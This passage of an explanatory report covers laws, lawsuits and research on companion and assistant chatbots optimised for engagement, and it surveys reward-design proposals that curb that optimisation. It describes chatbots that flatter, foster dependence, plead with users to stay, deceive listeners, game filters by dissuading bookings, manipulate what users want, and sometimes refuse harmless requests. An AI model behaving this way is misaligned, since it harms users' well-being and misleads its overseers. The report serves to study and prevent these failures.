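Chinese critics doubt that the central bans will work. Zhang Ying (2026), in *Internet Law Review*, points out that general-purpose chatbots can also create dependence, but the rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't offer continuing emotional interaction. A user may start by asking for homework help and end up confiding in the same chatbot every night. Zhang also asks how anyone will apply the bans on excessive pandering and on inducing dependence. In a 2026 law article, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin argue that the rules' standard for identifying vulnerable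 people is too narrow and should include mental condition.

Some companies have already changed their apps. *People's Daily* found in August that companion apps including EVE and MoMood required adults to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact. Some platforms locked minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Yao Rong, an education professor quoted in the article, said that adding pop-ups and a minors' mode does not prove that a platform has done its duty, because its design may still lure users into continuing to use it.

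### What each law reaches

| Law | Reaches the reward? | Reaches product features? | Must a regulator show harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5 | Only as evidence | Manipulative techniques | Yes, actual or likely |
| New York, 2026 | Only if it overrides guardrails | Yes, for minors | No |
| California, SB 243 | No | Notices, breaks and crisis protocol | No |
| China, 2026 | Through the ban on certain goals | Yes, including exit | For some bans |

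None of these laws restricts which metric a company may train a chatbot to maximise. A feature ban can still change what the company rewards in training, because a company that risks a fine for every flattering reply to a child has good reason to penalise flattery. But training against a list of forbidden features may teach a model to replace them with others, as filtering did in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment. This risk is one argument for letting New York's attorney general extend the list.

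### Lawsuits and complaints

Courts have had to apply older laws on defective products and unfair business practices to these designs. The main cases concern young people who died.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to make him intensely dependent on them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this and similar suits, so no jury decided whether the design had contributed to his death.

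The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that GPT-4o's design fostered psychological dependence and that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, which OpenAI disputes. Assembly member Alex Bores cited the case in arguing for New York's law, which he sponsored, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

State governments are now suing as well. Levy reports that eight states jointly sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults in breach of consumer protection laws. The case is only weeks old, and the claims are unproven.

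At the federal level, advocacy groups complained about Replika to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in January 2025. They alleged that Replika's marketing was deceptive and its design encouraged emotional dependence. Such a complaint doesn't oblige the FTC to act. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from engagement, but it did not accuse any of them of breaking the law.

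Unlike outside testers, people who sue a chatbot company can demand its internal documents, which are the best evidence of what the company rewarded and what it knew. But it is very hard to prove that a chatbot's design, rather than an illness or a crisis at home, led to a particular death, and settlements leave that question unresolved.

### Free speech

In the United States, the most serious legal objection is that these laws restrict speech. New York's list includes opinions, flattery and emotional appeals, all of which a person can legally direct at a teenager in conversation or in a novel. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and rejected the argument that games lose free speech protection because they are interactive. Courts had since blocked related California laws, including one on online products that children are likely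 to use, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California Legislature.

Supporters can reply that a company that trains a model to keep a child talking is designing a product, and product design has never been immune from regulation. The judge in Garcia's case was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but hers was a preliminary ruling by one trial court, and the settlement ended any chance of an appeal.

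The argument that these rules regulate product design rather than speech is stronger for some rules than others. A ban on unpredictable rewards, or a duty to stop when the user asks, does little to restrict which ideas a chatbot may express, while a ban on personal opinions comes much closer to regulating what it says. If a court strikes down the speech-related clauses of New York's law, its severability clause is meant to keep the rest in force.

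Vagueness makes this worse. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". It's hard to say, for example, whether GPT-5's "Good question" is flattery. The rule on emotions could also discourage useful questions. If a girl mentions that she hasn't eaten since Tuesday, asking how she feels might go beyond a direct response to her prompt. The attorney general can clarify such cases by regulation, but companies have to comply within about two months of the signing.

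### Age checks

A law that protects only minors requires companies to find out who is a minor. New York's definition covers users whom an operator actually knows to be under 18, which on its own could encourage operators not to ask. But the law also requires operators to check a user's age before offering the restricted features. They can accept a user's statement that they are a minor, but must verify a claim to be an adult.

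Adults therefore have to prove their age to use all the features of an ordinary chatbot, and some will reasonably object. People tell chatbots about affairs, illnesses and debts, and a leak that linked those conversations to an identity document would do them serious harm. China's approach, which uses names and identity numbers, carries this risk.

New York tries to reduce the privacy risk of age checks. Companies must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. They must normally delete the data straight after the check. These safeguards answer part of the privacy objection, but anonymous methods such as estimating age from a face make mistakes, especially near the age limit. A company could also avoid checks by giving everyone the restricted version, which would protect privacy, but adults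 would lose the features withheld from minors.

### Conflicting state rules

The Business Council of New York State opposed an earlier version of the bill, arguing that it would cover homework tutors, language-learning apps and coding assistants that pose none of the dangers of a companion chatbot. The final exemptions cover a tool only if it can't respond outside its purpose, and a maths tutor built on a general model usually can.

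Companies face different duties in each state. A chatbot that compliments a 16-year-old and remembers last week's exams could comply with California's SB 243 but break New York's law. A large company can build a version for each state or apply the strictest rules everywhere, but a small one may just block teenagers. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and a single national rule would be simpler to follow.

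States reply that no such rule exists. Congress has done little, and Levy reports that governors who would prefer federal action have gone ahead without it. Differences between states also have some value while nobody knows which kind of law works. From January, New York will forbid many features that California's SB 243 does not forbid, so researchers could compare what the same companies' chatbots say to teenagers in the two states.

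## Proposed limits on what a system may be rewarded for

No law yet restricts which metric a company may train a chatbot to maximise, so proposals to limit the reward have come from developers and researchers. A company could adopt some of these simply by deciding to, while others require it to estimate what a user would have wanted if they had never opened the app.

### Leaving engagement out

A company could choose not to reward engagement, and OpenAI has partly promised this. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published about three months after the flattering update, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that less time spent in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But OpenAI still tracks how often people return, so the promise applies more to the length of visits than to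 how often they happen.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains a related rule that neither users nor outside businesses can override. The assistant may not pursue goals beyond those its instructions entail, and the first example of a forbidden goal is revenue or upselling for OpenAI. If a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan, the assistant should point out that the free plan may be enough. The rule's text doesn't mention time spent using the assistant, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

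Anthropic has made a similar commitment. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026 and uses in training, it asks the model not to flatter people or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in their real interest.

These promises have some gaps. Someone has to decide which time is "non-beneficial", and a company that profits from that time has a conflict of interest. OpenAI's rule covers revenue for companies that provide language models, but not revenue for a shop that builds a sales assistant on one. OpenAI gives a car salesbot as an example of a legitimate product.

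The bigger gap is that a rule about an assistant's goals doesn't cover how a company chooses between versions of a model. A company can choose the version that won an A/B test because people came back to it, as happened with HH in April 2025, even if that model has no goal of keeping anyone talking.

Outsiders can check some of these limits by observing a model's behaviour. OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios covering as much of the Model Spec as possible, and reports that its models have followed the Spec better over time. Researchers could also count the messages urging users to stay in conversations with each new release, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps. But OpenAI says some of its commitments go beyond directly measurable behaviour, to what it intends in training. Even if transcripts show no harm, the model may have been rewarded for engagement.

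To check the intention, an auditor would need the list of rewards and their weights, and the records of which candidate models the company rejected. The rejected models may be the most useful evidence. Suppose that in twenty past decisions, the version with the best return rate did worse on the company's other tests. If the company released that version in seventeen of them, it is choosing models by return rate, regardless of its stated policy.

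Even if a company kept its promise to leave engagement out of the reward, its system could still learn to flatter, because people who rate answers can also prefer flattery. A company that ignored how people react would also be slower to notice faults such as refusing harmless requests, which Meta's characters became much less likely to do while the company was optimising them for engagement. It might also lose customers to a competitor that did reward engagement. These two drawbacks are the main argument for keeping the signal and limiting its influence.

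### Using the signal weakly

The most common limit is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)] - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second term, the KL divergence, grows as the trained model writes more replies that the reference model would rarely write, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly training penalises this. If a reply scores $\Delta$ higher than the alternatives, ideal training multiplies its odds by $e^{\Delta/\kappa}$.

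Suppose the reference model answers departing users with a plea to stay 2% of the time, and the plea scores 0.3 higher than any other reply. The trained model then gives this plea 29% of the time with $\kappa = 0.1$ and about 5% of the time with $\kappa = 0.3$.

The penalty helped Jaques and colleagues' chatbot write normal sentences, but it limits good changes as well as harmful ones. If a clear explanation also started at 2% and scored 0.3 higher, the penalty would hold it back just as much. Using the penalty also assumes that the reference model is safe, which is a poor assumption for a companion character that begged people to stay before this training.

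Nie and colleagues use a changing reference for Meta's characters, a running average of the initial model and later checkpoints. The penalty for earlier changes therefore shrinks as training continues, so it limits how fast the model drifts more than how far it drifts overall.

A cap works differently, by setting a maximum amount of optimisation:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le d$$

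Meta's rule that the win rate should stay below 65% is a cap of this kind, with a different measure of distance. Best-of-n selection has a built-in cap, because choosing among $n$ independent candidates can't make any kind of reply more than $n$ times as common. With four candidates, the plea that started at 2% can reach at most 8%, however highly the reward model scores it.

This guarantee disappears if the company trains the model to imitate the winners and then repeats the process. If the imitation is perfect, the plea reaches about 8% after one round and 28% after two. Han and colleagues repeatedly picked the best of four replies during training and also used a KL penalty, but their assistants still learned to say goodbye too often.

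Developers can also look for specific tricks. Nie and colleagues compare chosen and rejected replies for features such as length, emoji and stock phrases, to see whether annotators or reward models favour superficial habits. They cut repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60% with the help of a program that removed them from the training data. This works for habits that a program can count, but developers have to think of each habit first, and few would have thought to check for "bye".

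### Engagement above a floor of helpfulness

After finding the goodbyes, Han and colleagues suggested rewarding hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high. They describe the idea in words, but it is easy to write down:

$$\max_{y}\ E(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(x,y) \ge h$$

Here $E$ is the predicted user signal, $H$ is the helpfulness score and $h$ is the floor. Their experiment combined the rewards by weight, with a separate set of prompts for each. So the helpfulness model apparently did not judge the replies that the system scored for their chance of receiving a heart. A floor would require both scores for the same reply.

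The invented scores below compare a floor with a weighted sum, $0.7H + 0.3E$. In the first situation, a user says hello partway through a chat, and the signal is a heart. In the second, the user from the 1 a.m. conversation says they should go to bed, and the signal is another message.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Signal | Weighted sum | Signal, if above a floor of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello: asks what they need | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.62 | **0.20** |
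| Hello: says goodbye | 0.56 | 0.90 | **0.66** | Ruled out |
| Bedtime: wishes them good night | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Bedtime: asks about the sister | 0.72 | 0.71 | **0.72** | **0.71** |

The helpfulness floor blocks the misplaced goodbye but would still allow one when someone is leaving. It doesn't help the user who wants to sleep, because the question about the sister is just helpful enough to pass. Among replies that pass, only engagement counts, so the system may choose the least helpful one. Raising the floor to 0.75 would fix this conversation, but in others it might rule out every reply except a lecture.

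A company also has to apply the helpfulness floor to each reply, because a model could meet a high average while giving terrible advice to 2% of users. The floor is only as reliable as the model that measures helpfulness. When Williams and colleagues filtered out invented bookings, their chatbot learned to talk people out of booking, and the filter didn't catch it.

Safety probably needs a separate minimum standard. Han and colleagues found that the heart reward tended to conflict with safety, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal even when refusing is right. Removing such examples from the reward model's training data hardly reduced the bias.

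### Asking again later

Users usually give a thumbs-up before they know how things turned out. Someone told that their table is booked is pleased straight away, but may learn at the restaurant that it isn't. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting feedback after the consequences are known.

They argue that people who rate a reply immediately are really rating the outcome they expect, and the reply itself has shaped that expectation. Let $U$ be how good the outcome is for the user. The two kinds of reward are then roughly

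$$r_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[\,U \mid \text{reply}\,], \qquad r_{\text{later}} = U(\text{what happened})$$

The first expectation is the user's own prediction, as its subscript indicates. A chatbot can therefore raise $r_{\text{now}}$ either by making a better booking or by making the user overconfident, but only the better booking raises $r_{\text{later}}$.

Waiting weeks for every rating would be impractical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences. A language model continues the story until the customer has bought the product or gone without it, and the rater sees this before giving a score. In tests on shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, models trained this way served users' goals better than models trained on immediate feedback, and people who tried them agreed. Liang and colleagues also argue mathematically that the method helps even if the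 simulated outcomes are based on the AI's own understanding of the world, because the rater no longer relies on expectations inflated by the reply.

This proposal is the most promising of the inexpensive ones for tasks with a clear result, such as bookings and purchases. OpenAI has moved in a similar direction, saying in August 2025 that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

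Hindsight feedback works less well when the consequences never become visible. The user whom a chatbot talked out of seeing *Swan Lake* would have no complaint a month later, because she wouldn't know that the ticket system had failed. A simulator could show her the error, but only if the developer had thought to include it. The method is weakest for Alice, whose assistant soothed away her worries about unhealthy food. By the time anyone asks, she is content and gives the assistant full marks.

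### Removing the reason to change the user

Alice's assistant gains by changing what she wants. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing that gain from the reward. They start from a causal diagram, which for Alice has two paths from the reply to her rating:

- reply → quality of the advice → rating
- reply → what Alice wants → rating

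Ordinary training rewards the assistant for whatever reaches the rating by either path. A path-specific objective gives credit only for the first. If $f(y, W)$ is the rating that reply $y$ would get from someone with wishes $W$, the two rewards are

$$R_{\text{ordinary}}(y) = f\big(y,\, W(y)\big), \qquad R_{\text{path}}(y) = f\big(y,\, W(y_0)\big)$$

where $W(y)$ is what Alice wants after reading the reply, and $W(y_0)$ is what she would have wanted after some neutral reply $y_0$.

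Suppose Alice would rate reassurance about fast food 9 out of 10 after being reassured, but would have rated it only 4 before the assistant influenced her. She would rate help with cooking 6 after a difficult week of trying, but would have rated it 7 beforehand. Ordinary training uses the later ratings and so favours reassurance by 9 to 6, while the path-specific objective uses the earlier ones and favours cooking by 7 to 4. Under that objective, the assistant could still reassure her, but it would earn no reward for changing her mind.

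No log contains the second pair of ratings. Once the assistant has reassured Alice, a developer can't observe the 4 she would have given without that reassurance. The developer would have to predict it with a model of users, perhaps trained on people who had only just started using the product, and errors in that model would become errors in the reward. The experiments by Farquhar and colleagues are small simulations in which the researchers know how the variables affect one another.

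A chatbot with no incentive to change someone's wishes may still change them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues intend their method for things that are easy to manipulate deliberately but fairly stable otherwise. People's long-term goals may be like this, but a lonely person's mood probably isn't.

A further problem is that much of the value of conversation comes from changing what people want. A friend who persuades you to see a doctor does this. An objective that ignores all such changes gives an assistant no credit for doing the same, and a developer who wants to reward good changes must specify which ones are good.

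Finally, the company has to use the same objective when it chooses between models. If it trains with a path-specific reward but releases whichever version retains the most people in an A/B test, it reintroduces the path that the reward excluded.

### Penalising changes in what people want

Some researchers would go further and make the system pay for changing people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worked on systems that choose which posts or videos to show. In its simplest form, their idea is to subtract a penalty from the engagement reward:

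$$R' = R - \lambda\, d(u, u_0)$$

Here $u$ is what the person wants after using the system, $u_0$ is what they would have wanted without it, $d$ is the distance between the two, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty.

Suppose this were applied to a companion chatbot. Its user, Dana, has just moved to a new city and wants to spend three evenings a week with other people. She tells the chatbot that she feels awkward about going out tonight. One candidate reply says that people are exhausting and suggests that she and the chatbot watch a film together. It has an engagement reward of 0.7, and after a month of such replies she would want only one evening a week with other people. The other candidate reminds her of the choir she mentioned. It has an engagement reward of 0.5, and after a month of such replies she would want four.

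Without a penalty, the film wins. With $\lambda = 0.3$ per evening, the result depends on the baseline:

| Baseline for what Dana would want | Evenings | Film | Choir |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she wants today | 3 | 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 | 0.5 − 0.3 = **0.2** |
| A month without the app, if she settles in | 4 | 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 | 0.5 − 0 = **0.5** |
| A month without the app, if she withdraws | 1 | 0.7 − 0 = **0.7** | 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 |
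| A month with the current version of the app | 2 | 0.7 − 0.3 = **0.4** | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 |

The choir scores better on the first two baselines and the film on the others. If Dana would have withdrawn anyway, no value of $\lambda$ can help, because the film leaves her exactly where she would have been, and the formula counts the large change the choir makes as interference, even though it rescues her.

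A company would find the last row easiest to use, since its A/B tests already compare new versions with the current one. But that row is the worst choice if the current version has been keeping Dana at home. To estimate the rows without the app, a company could ask some new users to wait a month before starting, then survey both groups. This would give an average for people like Dana, but it wouldn't show how she herself would have fared without the app.

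Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained a model on past behaviour to predict how users' preferences would change under recommenders not yet deployed. They treated some changes as safe, such as those that would have occurred naturally, and penalised the system for causing others. In simulations, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement. The simulated users' preferences were known, but a real company infers what users want mostly from what they do, which can have other causes. For example, a user may be staying in because she has flu.

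Two years later, in the paper that introduced Alice, Carroll, Foote and colleagues argued that no simple rule is likely to solve the problem. They compared eight ways of defining what an assistant should maximise when people's preferences change. Each either rewards some influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be much use.

Rewarding the chatbot for satisfying whatever Dana wants at each moment encourages it to make her easy to satisfy. Judging everything by what she wants at the end is worse, because the chatbot helps shape those wants. Judging everything by what she wanted on the day she moved would stop it from adapting if she later found that she really did like quiet evenings. A stricter rule would allow only influence that every version of Dana would endorse. The chatbot could then hardly mention the choir, because a Dana who had learned to prefer films might object.

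They also found that rewarding only short-term effects helps in some cases, because the system is then not rewarded for changing a person slowly. But repeated rounds of selection can bring the longer-term incentive back.

These arguments are convincing against using the penalty as a complete definition of good behaviour, but less convincing against using it for monitoring. A company could calculate the shift from several baselines without including any of these measurements in the reward, and have someone investigate whenever a new version moves many people's wishes in the same direction.

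### Rewarding something better

The remaining option is to reward what people actually care about. For honesty, researchers have a reasonably good version of this. Abdulhai and colleagues, who checked a simulated buyer's beliefs against the facts about a house, call the gap between the two belief misalignment. In simplified form, with $k$ facts, it is

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big|\,b_i - \phi_i\,\big|$$

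where $\phi_i$ is 1 if fact $i$ is true and 0 if it is false, and $b_i$ is the listener's estimate of the chance that it is true.

A buyer might think there is a 50% chance that a house has a garage when it has none. If the seller mentions "plenty of room for your cars" and the buyer's estimate rises to 90%, the gap between the buyer's belief and the truth is 0.9. If the seller avoids the subject, the gap stays at 0.5. If the seller admits that there is no garage and the estimate falls to 10%, the gap is 0.1. A program that only counted false statements might find none in any of the three replies.

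An older measure that Abdulhai and colleagues tested adds up how far the listener's beliefs move. In this example, the hint and the admission both move the buyer by 40 points, so they get the same deception score. The penalty on preference shift has the same fault, since it counts a move towards the choir the same as a move away from it. A change in belief can be checked against the facts, but nobody has a similar standard for what Dana ought to want.

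Belief misalignment matched people's judgements of deception more closely than the other measures tested. Models deceived the listener in about 26% of their turns, even when their instructions looked harmless. Training over whole conversations with a reward against deception greatly reduced it, as described earlier. This shows that a reward can make a model more honest as well as less, but the result may not carry over to a suspicious buyer, because the simulated listeners used in training believed most of what they heard.

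Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue in *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) that developers should judge an AI by its effects within the relationship a person forms with it. They use the term *social reward hacking* for a system's use of social cues, such as warmth or apparent affection, to earn a short-term reward in ways that harm the person's long-term well-being. They draw on a psychological theory that people need to feel competent, direct their own lives and have close relationships. In their view, a good AI companion would support all three needs, including close relationships with other humans.

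That framework describes what Dana needs much better than the number of messages she sends, but a developer who wanted to train on it would have to turn it into a number. The obvious choice is a questionnaire, which a system can also game. A chatbot rewarded for lower loneliness scores could lower Dana's score by introducing her to the choir or by convincing her that talking to a chatbot counts as company.

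People who get worse may also stop answering surveys. Suppose ten users each rate their well-being as 6 out of 10. Two of them then fall to 2 and ignore the next survey. The true average is now 5.2, but the average of the answers is still 6. A reward based on those answers would give the chatbot no reason to change how it treats those two users.

OpenAI has relied more on experts. It said that over 90 physicians in more than 30 countries had helped build scoring guides for complex conversations. It later made the handling of emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment that could replace support from other people, a standard expectation for future models. Search Engine Journal reports that, in OpenAI's own tests and reviews by clinicians, an October 2025 update reduced unwanted replies by 65% to 80%.

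Expert ratings have an advantage over a thumbs-up because experts can notice things that a user in distress can't. But experts judge the transcript and don't see what happens next. If their scoring guide gives points for encouraging contact with friends or professionals, a model may learn to add a helpline number to every reply to a sad message. Meta's heart-trained assistant did something like this for a different reason. When a user was having a bad day, it ended its reply with a list of resources, while the baseline ended by asking what was on their mind.

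A company could instead reward the chatbot for helping people keep to goals they set themselves. On a Sunday, the app might ask Dana how late she wants to chat that week and how many evenings she wants to go out. The following Sunday, it would ask whether the week had gone as she hoped. This respects her judgement more than a clinician's guide does, and it rewards the chatbot for ending conversations by the time she chose.

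The chatbot could still game this by persuading her during the week to set easier goals. To make that harder, the company could put the questions on a separate screen that the model doesn't write, fix the time in advance, and keep the original goal in the calculation even if she later changes it. If she changes it, the company must again ask whether she has learned something about herself or the chatbot has worn her down. The company could at least show her both answers and the conversations in between, and let her decide.
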